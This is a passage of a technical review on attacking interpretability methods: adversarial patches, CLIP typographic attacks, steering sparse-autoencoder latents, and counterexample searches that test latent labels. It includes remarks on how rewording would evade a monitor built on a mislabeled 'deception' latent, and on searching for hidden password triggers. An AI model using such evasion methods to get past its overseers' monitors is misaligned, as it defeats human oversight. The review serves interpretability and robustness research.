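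These are good results for hand-designed attacks, but Carter and colleagues tested only one network, on images from its training set. They also warn that many comparisons between classes yield no useful patch, and that patches found by automated search work much more reliably.

### Searching for attacks that people can describe

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, combined an automated search with human interpretation. Ordinary adversarial patches often look like noise, so they reveal little about what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues instead had an image generator draw the patch, and adjusted the generator's internal activations by an amount δ to minimise the average of

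CE(C(A(x, δ)), y) + R(δ).

Here A(x, δ) is the picture x with the patch pasted in, C is the classifier, and CE is a loss that falls as C assigns a higher probability to the target class y. The average covers many pictures, positions and transformations, so the patch's effect doesn't depend on the details of one photograph. R penalises fine-grained patterns and, in "disguised" attacks, patches that look fake or resemble the target class.

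The patches covered a sixteenth of the picture and fooled a ResNet-50 more effectively than patches optimised pixel by pixel. Pasting in a real photograph of the target class hardly worked, with the network's confidence in that class averaging 0.0024. Ten disguised patches, chosen as the best of 100, also worked to some extent when printed and photographed next to everyday objects. The network's confidence in the target class then averaged 0.31, but varied widely between photographs.

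A patch might contain a recognisable object and still fool the network because of some pattern that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues therefore used the patches only to form a hypothesis, then tested it with natural objects. The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained colourful circles. When the researchers pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55 per cent confidence in "bee" to 97 per cent in "fly".

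This shows that such combinations exist, but not how often people can find them. For most of these attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six of 50 images on which the chosen object worked best. They call this part of their evaluation a proof of concept. The patches also depended on the original picture, since those that caused bees to be classified as flies differed from those that caused traffic lights to be classified as flies. The interpretation "colourful circles suggest a fly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what else is in the picture.

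### Writing words on pictures

Some neurons in CLIP respond both to an object and to words about it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this to design typographic attacks, which mislead the model with written words. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. An attacker can also use handwritten labels, which require only pen and paper.

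Goh and colleagues measured each attack's success on 1,000 images, writing the text at eight fixed places in each image. The text changed about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels.

| Text | Target class | How they found the text | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4 |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying short class names | 62.2 |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5 |
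| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4 |

The "shark" attack required no knowledge of any neuron, but it worked better than two of the three attacks that did. Someone who knew only that CLIP responds to written words might also have guessed "trash". The attacks are therefore strong evidence that CLIP's answer depends on written words, but weaker evidence that particular neurons are responsible. The "trash" attack worked even though the neuron behind it also responds to necklaces. Researchers could test that neuron's role by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

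Later work has made these attacks easier to produce and study. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt describe neurons in words and use this method to generate adversarial images automatically. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built SCAM, a benchmark that compares real-world typographic attacks with versions of the same pictures that have the text removed or added digitally. The comparison isolates the effect of the text.

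### Testing dictionaries by editing latents

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that an interpretation remains a hypothesis until someone tests it with a controlled intervention. They encode an activation, change one latent, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error, so that nothing else changes. Editing latents for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way.

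The edit bypasses the encoder, so it tests how the latent's direction affects the output but not whether the latent fires on the right pictures, which its label also implies. A latent could push the output towards "blue jay" when someone raises its activation by hand, and still fire on pictures of blue cars.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues measured how many latents clearly affect the output. They raised one latent to a very high value in every part of the picture and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score averages the squared changes over many pictures and sums them across words. If the edit moves all the probability evenly onto n words that started near zero, the score is about 1/n. Their threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a latent that concentrates the output on about ten words.

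In a sample of 12,000 latents from layer 11, 1,322 passed this threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability onto a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of latents were steerable, as was a similar proportion of neurons. The dictionary's advantage is its size. A quarter of the dictionary, about 12,000 latents, reached about 550 words, while a quarter of the layer, only 192 neurons, reached about 50. The average neuron therefore reached more words than the average latent.

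A high score doesn't mean a latent has a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still count as highly specific. Some of the other 85 to 90 per cent of latents may still be meaningful, because they might affect the output only in combination with others or represent something outside the vocabulary.

Joseph and colleagues also used the dictionary to defend against typographic attacks. They compared ordinary pictures with copies that had words written on them, selected the latents that were much more active on the copies, and added any latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. This gave 495 of the 49,152 latents. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 per cent and from 54 to 79 per cent, and lowered accuracy on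 ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points.

This supports the interpretation better than steering does, because removing the latents could help only if they fired on the attacked pictures. The researchers also chose the latents using computer-generated text, and the defence still worked on other sets of attacks. However, they added some latents only because these overlapped with the others, so the result doesn't show that each one represents writing. A dictionary also isn't the only way to find where CLIP processes text. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a defence that starts from linear probes.

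### Steering a language model with unrelated latents

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that strengthening one latent makes the model more likely to express another if their directions overlap, even when their labels are unrelated. They call this overlap "interference" and measure it as the cosine between the two decoder directions.

They used dictionaries of 32,768 latents for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Language models wrote the labels, and an embedding model measured how similar any two labels were. Gong and colleagues picked 180 target latents in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small. They paired these with about 2,700 and 7,200 other latents respectively, whose labels were dissimilar and whose overlaps with the target ranged from near zero to above 0.4. Each trial then had four steps:

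1. Find the tokens that most strongly activate the target latent, such as place names.
2. Take an unfinished sentence that one of these tokens could complete, such as "In the next week, we will go to".
3. Add the other latent's direction to the model's activation at strengths between −20 and 20.
4. Measure how far the predicted next tokens move towards the target tokens, and keep the strength that works best.

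The measure in the last step is

c = Σ O(t) · max cos(E_t, E_s), summing over every token t in the vocabulary.

O(t) is the probability of token t, E_t is its embedding, and the maximum is over the target tokens s. The effect of steering is the relative change in c. A second measure is the sum of the target tokens' probabilities.

The effect grew with overlap in both models, even after Gong and colleagues controlled for label similarity, but it was much smaller in GPT-2 Small. In one example from Pythia-70M, steering with a latent for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 0.025 and that of "London" by 0.012.

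Some of this follows from the geometry. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.4, the first equals 0.4 times the second plus a part at right angles to it, so adding 20 units of the first also adds 8 units of the second. The result confirms that the model responds to the shared part, but this is close to steering with a smaller amount of the target direction. It doesn't show that the surname latent disturbs the model's handling of places in ordinary text, where there is no steering.

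The measure can also increase when steering has the wrong effect. In an example from GPT-2 Small, the target was "expressions of sadness", and the sentence was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering raised "grateful", "blessed" and "excited", and lowered "bad" and "guilty". Words for opposite emotions can have similar embeddings, so c might rise even as the output becomes more cheerful.

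### A stronger method that does not follow the overlaps

Gong and colleagues also steered with token gradients. They took the token that most strongly activates the interfering latent and computed a gradient meant to capture the token's influence on the activation at that layer. Steering with this gradient had about ten times the effect of steering with the latent's direction. But the effect hardly depended on the overlap between the interfering and target latents, and the target's gradient worked less well than the gradients of the interfering latents.

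Both findings are a problem for the claim that overlap causes the effect. If it did, a latent with an overlap of 0.5 should have far more influence than one with 0.05, and the target should have the most influence because it overlaps completely with itself. The weaker method's results fit the first prediction, but the stronger method's results fit neither.

Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients aren't tied to the overlaps the dictionary measures, and that autoencoder latents are partly arbitrary. That is reasonable, but it means the dictionary's overlaps don't explain the larger effects. The gradient vectors might still work through overlaps in the model that the dictionary misses. Researchers could check this by testing whether the cosine between each gradient vector and the target's direction predicts the effect.

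General disruption is another possible explanation. The sentences already make a word of the target type likely, so anything that lowers the probability of words like "the" and "a" could raise the probability of a target word. In Llama 3.1 8B, one gradient vector raised the probability of "Paul" by 0.261 after "Nobody expected the mysterious package to be from", while "the" fell by 0.104 and "a" by 0.078. Disruption can't fully explain the effect, because vectors from highly overlapping latents beat a random baseline in a check on one layer of Pythia-70M. But the vectors do have side effects. Even at a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The average reduction was 2.77 per cent.

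### Do the overlaps transfer to larger models?

Gong and colleagues used the two small models to choose tokens, then tested them on larger ones. Gradient steering raised relevant tokens in the top ten predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B more than 95 per cent of the time for types such as locations, names and emotions. They call these models black boxes, but the method computes gradients inside the larger model and edits its activations. It also relies on the kind of vector whose effect doesn't follow the overlaps.

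Adding text to the prompt is a better test because it requires no access to the model and produces an actual adversarial input. Gong and colleagues inserted tokens that activate highly overlapping latents in the small models and counted how often words of the target type rose into the top 30 predictions. The table shows how many percentage points better these tokens did than random tokens.

| Target type | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
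|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Numbers | 0.9 | −4.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| People | −3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Emotions | 5.5 | 3.1 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| Time | 4.0 | 10.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

In the three larger models, the chosen tokens beat random ones in 20 of 24 cases, by about 1.5 points on average. Fifteen of these gains were statistically significant. Tokens from highly overlapping latents also beat tokens from moderately overlapping ones in 18 of the 24 cases, as the theory predicts. There seems to be some transfer, but the effect is too small to give an attacker much control.

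The results from the small models make this harder to interpret. The tokens did worse than random tokens in seven of 16 cases there, although they should work there first because Gong and colleagues measured the overlaps in those models. The tokens for animals failed in both small models but worked in all three larger ones, which is strange if the attack exploits an overlap inherited from the small models.

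Ordinary associations between words might explain some of the transfer. Gong and colleagues used two language models as judges to look for connections in 459,229 pairs of latents that overlapped in both small models but had dissimilar labels. At least one judge found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent of the pairs. In a separate test, a model compared two pairs with equally dissimilar labels, one highly overlapping and one barely overlapping, and chose the highly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time. Short labels evidently miss some real connections. For example, one pair linked playing cards with citations in economics, apparently because "Card" is also an economist's surname. Any model trained on similar text could learn such a link, whether or not it stores the two meanings in overlapping directions.

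In a final experiment, Gong and colleagues changed single neurons instead of latents. Neurons connected to more groups of latents generally affected the output more. Amplifying a neuron connected to more than 500 groups had a very large effect, but silencing it had little. A neuron can hardly be essential to hundreds of features if silencing it barely changes the output, so the large effect of amplification may partly reflect how unnatural the resulting activation is.

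### What a successful attack proves about an interpretation

If adding a baseball to a picture of a whale makes a network label it a shark, the network's answer depends on something about baseballs, at least in pictures of whales. This is weaker evidence for the interpretation that suggested the baseball if the attack was likely to succeed anyway. If an irrelevant object has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to work, someone who tries ten of them has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The prediction is much more convincing if the researcher writes it down first, tests it on new pictures and compares it with obvious guesses, such as the name of the target class.

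A successful attack can also show that a label is incomplete. The baseball attack worked because a detector that seemed to provide evidence for sharks also responded to baseball stitching. If that detector were a latent labelled "shark teeth", the label would omit the stitching, and a monitor relying on it would raise false alarms on images of baseballs. The analyst's fuller interpretation, "shark teeth or baseball stitching", would fit the result.

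Failures are harder to interpret. The noodles left the answer unchanged in more than half of the pictures, but they may still have raised the probability of "wok" without raising it above that of "frying pan". Recording the change in probability would detect this effect, which a count of changed answers misses.

No one working on dictionaries has yet used a single latent's label and examples to predict an input that fools the model, confirmed that the latent fires on that input, and then set the latent to zero to see whether the correct answer returns. Joseph and colleagues came closest, but they silenced 495 latents at once and started from known attacks.

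## Do written explanations of latents survive a search for counterexamples?

A language model usually labels a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, but many patterns can fit the same few texts. Suppose a latent's ten strongest examples all come from worked solutions to maths problems, and each contains the words "First, I need to". The labels "step-by-step reasoning" and "the phrase 'First, I need to'" fit all ten equally well. Telling them apart requires a text with only one of these properties, such as a proof without the phrase or a note about household chores with it. Top examples seldom include such texts, so the labelling model can give the grander label even when the latent only detects the phrase.

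The usual check, in which a language model uses the label to predict where the latent fires, is too easy to catch this. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns they had kept at or near random values. The labels for these autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated tests, compared with 0.90 for the labels of fully trained autoencoders.

Some labels fail when someone looks beyond the top examples. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined a GPT-2 latent that Neuronpedia labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fired on 47.5 per cent of all inputs and responded about equally to two different meanings of each of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Across the dictionaries they tested, 18 to 36 per cent of the latents active on words with several meanings did not distinguish the meanings,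 and a dictionary four times larger did no better. They conclude that these latents detect the form of a word, but that doesn't fit the first latent well, because a latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs can hardly be detecting any particular word.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, without using example texts. In their best configuration, a judge found that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56.1 per cent of 1,000 latents with especially well-supported labels. At a late layer of the same model, agreement was 24.5 per cent. But the training labels also came from Neuronpedia, which had inferred them from top-activating texts, so agreement doesn't show that either label is right.

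Researchers met this problem with single neurons before they began to label latents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues reported that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something more complex, partly because any one collection of texts covers only a small part of English. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts its label described, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concepts.

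### Can a few words activate a "reasoning" latent?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, searched for counterexamples to the popular label "reasoning". Several groups had given this label to the latents that differed most between texts in which a model works through a problem and ordinary texts. But the two kinds of text also differ in style. Worked solutions contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so a latent that detects only those words would also stand out in the comparison.

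Ma and colleagues first repeated the comparison, using reasoning texts from two datasets, s1K (1,000 hard mathematics problems) and General Inquiry (about 6,000 questions on many subjects), and ordinary texts from the Pile, a large general collection. For each latent, they recorded the highest value in each text and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary texts divided by the standard deviation. They selected up to 100 latents with the highest d as candidates. They did this in 22 configurations, covering six open models, several layers, both datasets and two other ways of ranking the latents.

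They then listed the tokens on which each candidate latent fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding pairs that often occur together. Three tokens make up about 5 per cent of a 64-token text. For each latent, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the method with the largest effect.

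| Model | Candidates with a large effect, d ≥ 0.8 (%) | Candidates with any counted effect, d ≥ 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39 to 66 | 72 to 90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 to 54 | 45 to 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25 to 46 | 59 to 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 to 37 | 67 to 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 to 8 | 43 to 46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 to 2 | 43 to 56 |

In the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models, the share of candidates that responded to the inserted tokens ranged from 45 to 90 per cent. Across all 22 configurations, it ranged from 43 to 96 per cent, and the highest figures came from the other two ranking methods.

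These figures include some weak effects. If the values follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means that a random altered text activates the latent more than a random unaltered one only 56 per cent of the time. For a d of 0.8, it is 71 per cent. The inserted tokens had a large effect on between 23 and 66 per cent of the candidates in the main configurations, and on fewer than one in ten in the Gemma 2 models. Keeping the best of eight methods makes an effect easier to find, but the weak effects are probably real, because with 500 texts on each side even a d of 0.2 would seldom arise by chance.

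The results for activation size are also mixed. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 on real reasoning texts. But a few very large values dominate that average. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning texts.

At that layer, placing the tokens at the start of the text worked best for about 70 per cent of the candidates. Some of this effect may come from any out-of-place words, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested random tokens to check.

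### Letting a language model look for counterexamples

A latent that ignores inserted tokens might still respond to a style of writing. For up to 20 such latents in each configuration, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, search for counterexamples:

1. Gemini reads the latent's strongest tokens and several reasoning texts, with the activation at each token, and proposes what the latent detects.
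2. It writes five texts that fit this hypothesis but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if the latent's peak exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrases the reasoning texts that activate the latent most, keeping the meaning but changing the wording, to make five more candidates. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the peak stays below 5 per cent of the same maximum.
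4. It repeats the writing for up to ten rounds, and stops early once it has three of each.
5. It weighs the evidence and decides whether the latent is a genuine reasoning latent.

None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations passed, nor did any of 117 others in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. Gemini rejected 236 of the 248 with high confidence. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds, three quarters needed no more than two.

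The top examples for latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B were arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps, and the latent fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to". It fired just as strongly on a text that began "First, I need to wipe the table" and then described crumbs. When Gemini rewrote the stamp problem without the phrase, but kept the subtraction and the reason for it, the latent barely fired.

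### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why autoencoders might learn latents like this one. It describes the activation for a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g.

The direction v₁ is a cue that appears in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over n other directions, all at right angles to one another and to v₁. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, and the code z minimises

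‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where W is the dictionary and λ sets the penalty on active latents. Because the directions are at right angles, the search can choose each latent's value separately. The best choice is to reduce each amount by λ/2 and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varied content loses it in every one of its n directions, and the more directions it covers, the less there is in each. The theorem says that the average squared length of the content in the code is at most

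b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, every amount shrinks by 0.1. The cue falls from 1 to 0.9, which keeps 81 per cent of its squared length. If the content covers 10 directions, the code keeps about 59 per cent of its squared length. With 100 directions, the share is 15 per cent, and with 900 it is 0.04 per cent. A similar result holds for TopK. If 50 latents may be active and the content covers 3,000 directions, the code can keep at most about a third of it on average.

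The result depends on the content being spread thinly across many directions. If each piece of reasoning instead used a few directions strongly, out of a large set, those amounts would survive the penalty. Sparse autoencoders are designed for that second situation, and the theorem does not establish which is closer to the truth. It also does not distinguish a direction for a word from a direction for a thought. The direction v₁ could be anything that all reasoning texts share, and if the model had a single direction for "I am working through a problem", the code would keep that too. The theorem therefore explains how a dictionary could lose the varied content of reasoning, but not why the stable part should be a phrase. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for the experiments, which is about all it can support.

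### Would a genuine reasoning latent pass?

A result of zero out of 248 is informative only if a good latent could have passed. Ma and colleagues did not include a positive control, a latent or other detector already known to track its concept. They could have run the same search on a latent for French text, with English texts about France as possible false positives and reworded French as possible false negatives. A linear probe trained to detect reasoning would be a closer match. If Gemini rejected these as well, the search would be too strict to tell good latents from bad ones.

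Many latents that are useful on ordinary text might fail this test. To count as genuine, a latent has to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on ordinary text that borrows phrases from reasoning, and stay stable when the reasoning is reworded. Gemini can write up to 50 possible false positives and needs only three that make the latent fire. A latent that wrongly fired on one in ten of them would have about an 89 per cent chance of firing on at least three, even if Gemini's attempts did not improve between rounds.

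The test also relies on Gemini to determine what counts as reasoning, and Ma and colleagues report no human ratings of the texts it wrote. Some of the supposed false positives look like practical reasoning. One begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", then describes looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low. Another describes using the position of the holes to work out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. A latent for planning ought to fire on both. Some of the false negatives have lost the reasoning that was in the original text. One original lays out a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, starting with the training data, but its paraphrase only states that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection.

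The choice of texts may also have favoured stock phrases. Ma and colleagues describe cutting each reasoning text to its first 64 tokens. For a long solution, that keeps the opening, which typically contains a plan, and removes most of the reasoning. Latents for phrases like "First, I need to" would do well in such a comparison, while a latent for checking a result or abandoning a failed approach might never become a candidate.

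Ma and colleagues conclude only that a difference between a latent's responses to reasoning and ordinary texts is poor evidence for a "reasoning" label, and that conclusion holds up well. The objections above weaken the stronger claim that no reasoning latents exist, but the paper doesn't make it. It notes that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could respond to both a phrase and the reasoning that comes with it. The narrower conclusion also doesn't rest on Gemini alone. Latents for reasoning in general should rank highly on both datasets, but in the Gemma 3 models the top 100 latents for each had only 11 to 32 in common.

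In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues strengthened three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B and measured accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions. Accuracy never improved, and on the science questions it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but two of these drops are large. General disruption from steering could explain the drops, so the test provides little evidence about the label.

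### Writing new text to test a label

Researchers can also test a label by writing new text based on it and checking whether the latent fires. *SAGE* automates this. It gives GPT-5 a latent's ten strongest examples and prompts it for several competing explanations. GPT-5 then writes a sentence to test each one, checks how strongly the latent responds, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent as a detector of negative contractions ending in "n't". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the label to "can't".

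The comparison with Neuronpedia covered three models, with four layers per model and ten latents per layer. One measure was the share of sentences written from a label that pushed the latent above half of its highest value on the original examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for the agent's. The correlation between the activations a language model predicted from the label and the real ones differed much less, at 0.64 and 0.71. A label can evidently help to predict activations on existing text and still be a poor guide to what will activate the latent. The results for single layers are rough because each has so few latents, but the agent's labels did better on the first measure in all 12.

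Other tools take a similar approach. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses about latents in Gemma-2 2B. An earlier paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looks for close negatives, sentences that resemble a latent's examples and can expose an overly broad label.

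Someone who keeps testing until the answer looks right will often get that answer by luck. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes tests that stay valid whenever the researcher stops, and that limit the share of false findings across a dictionary. The tests check whether removing a latent affects the result, not whether its label is right.

All of these agents start from a description in words, so they can miss a pattern that nobody thought to describe. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with searches that use the latent itself. Its 205 latents come from dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B and a Llama model, and range from detectors of single words to detectors of languages and styles. The basic search, EPO, uses gradients to swap tokens, much like the one-token attacks, but also favors text to which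 the language model assigns high probability. In a variant, EPO-Inpainting, a second language model periodically rewrites everything except the most strongly activating tokens and a random selection of others, which makes the text more fluent.

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a text to activate each latent, using the latent's top examples and Neuronpedia label. Among texts about as predictable as typical human writing, EPO-Inpainting produced a stronger activation than GPT-4o for 98.6 per cent of latents. It also beat the strongest example from the training text for 96.9 per cent of latents, compared with 17.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

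The "top" examples behind most labels are therefore far from the strongest possible inputs. One latent seemed from its top examples to represent recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent mostly fired on the number "1", so its label misled GPT-4o. A search can correct a label, as in these two cases, but the win rates don't measure how often this happens, because a stronger activation may just come from a purer example of the same concept.

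Fluency is also hard to guarantee. A separate task used the search to make a story more likely to describe a healthcare plan as "rash". The search produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which relies on the medical meaning of the word.

Failing to find a counterexample is only weak support for a label. Graham and colleagues also tried to recover secret passwords from models trained to behave differently when a prompt contained them. EPO found one-token passwords in 5.1 per cent of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens, because a partly correct password gave the search no reward. A search could miss a rare combination of words that makes a latent fire for the same reason.

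### Wrong label or fragile latent?

When a latent doesn't activate on a text that fits its label, either the label is wrong or the latent is unreliable. "Reasoning" is the wrong label for latent 4010, which appears quite dependable as a detector of "First, I need to". The corrected label predicts both that the latent activates on the text about crumbs on the table and that it doesn't activate on the reworded sum. The case from Li and colleagues is different. They stopped a latent from activating at the word "hurled" by putting "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence, and no sensible label for verbs of movement would include that exception.

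| Test | If the label is wrong | If the latent is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Write new texts from the label | The latent often stays silent | The latent often fires, but small changes can silence it |
| Write new texts that imitate the examples, without using the label | The latent fires | The latent fires on some and not on others that look just as similar |
| Revise the label to cover the counterexamples, then test it on new texts | Predictions improve | Unexplained failures remain |

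Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test around the second row, so that a wrong label could not cause a failure. Adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. They also tested their human judges on known cases, a kind of control that the reasoning study lacked. The judges rated 96 per cent of genuine examples as closely related to the others or indistinguishable from them, and never gave those ratings to texts written for a different latent.

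On ordinary text, wrong labels may be the more common problem. Only about 6 per cent of the well-labelled latents in the sensitivity test failed to fire on at least half of the imitations, whereas in *SAGE*'s tests, sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels brought the latent to half its maximum less than a third of the time. These figures don't cover behaviour under attack, and the real gap between them is probably smaller than it looks, because the tests used different dictionaries and firing at all is much easier than reaching half the maximum.

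A single latent can have both problems, and a counterexample may be evidence of neither. If "First, I need to" leads the model to predict a plan, a planning latent could fire correctly on a text about crumbs, because the model represents a plan even though the text never gives one. A researcher can't rule this out from the text alone and would also have to test the model's state, for example by checking whether it continues the text with a plan.

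A monitor with a mislabeled latent needs a different remedy from one with a fragile latent. If a "deception" latent really detects a handful of phrases, anyone who words a message differently will evade it, without gradients or access to the model. Retraining the autoencoder to resist small perturbations would only make the latent detect those phrases more reliably. If the label is right but the latent is fragile, evasion takes a deliberate search, and a more robust encoder could make that search harder.

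## Can dictionaries be made robust to adversarial inputs?

Nobody appears to have published a dictionary that resists attacks on its latents. Researchers have tested remedies for related problems, such as latents that respond too narrowly or models that give harmful answers. Some change how the dictionary is trained, and others change the underlying model. Other options are to route the model's activations through the autoencoder or to clean up the latent values afterwards.

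### Training on damaged text

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced each token in the training text with "..." with a probability of 30 per cent, ran the model on the altered text and trained the autoencoder on the resulting activations. They mainly wanted to reduce feature absorption, which tends to occur when two properties often appear together. Replacing tokens at random breaks up some of those combinations.

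They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The table shows the scores at an L0 of 20. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, masked | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from absorption | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 73.5 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Variance explained (%) | 72.2 | 71.3 | 53.5 | 53.1 |

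Masking also helped classifiers trained on the latents handle unfamiliar data. Their average score over eight datasets rose by 1.48 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, though classifiers trained on the original activations still did better. The gains were less consistent at higher L0. At an L0 of 80, masking made absorption in Gemma slightly worse. The tables give one number per setting with no error estimate, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

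Masking might help against one-token attacks, because the autoencoder learns from text in which several tokens are out of place. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test this, and their training loss gives a reason for doubt. If h′ is the activation from the masked text, the loss is

‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ‖z′‖₁.

Both loss terms concern only the masked text, so the autoencoder can achieve a low loss even if it gives the masked and intact versions of a sentence completely different codes. To reward stability, the loss would also have to compare the two codes. A row of dots is also a much milder disturbance than a token selected by a search for its effect on the latents.

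### Pushing the directions apart

If overlapping directions cause interference, an obvious remedy is to reduce the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σ (d_i · d_j)²,

where the sum covers all pairs of dictionary directions. Their dictionary for Gemma-2 2B had 65,536 latents and therefore about two billion pairs, so at each step they applied the penalty to a random sample of 1,024 directions. They then froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it.

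To test the result, they replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another while the model solved a maths problem. In 3,960 swaps, the model used the new name 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent with none. Accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems did not differ significantly. Two other measures of side effects improved slightly with the strongest penalty but got worse with weaker ones.

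These swaps bypass the encoder, the part an attacker has to fool. The penalty applies only to the decoder's directions, and Costa and Tolooshams found that a trained encoder already cancels much of the overlap between latents that often fire together. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, no such penalty can reduce the root mean square overlap below about 0.02. Miller and colleagues leave open whether more orthogonal features would make a model harder to attack.

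*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) penalised large weights during training. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points then shared more latents, and steering succeeded about twice as often. This consistency could help an attacker train a substitute that more closely matches a company's private dictionary. Smaller weights also don't necessarily make a latent harder to flip, because halving a latent's weights, bias and threshold halves both its response to a movement of the activation and its margin. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a limit on how fast the best code can change as the activation moves, but an attacker may still be able to move the activation a long way.

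### What adversarial training would involve

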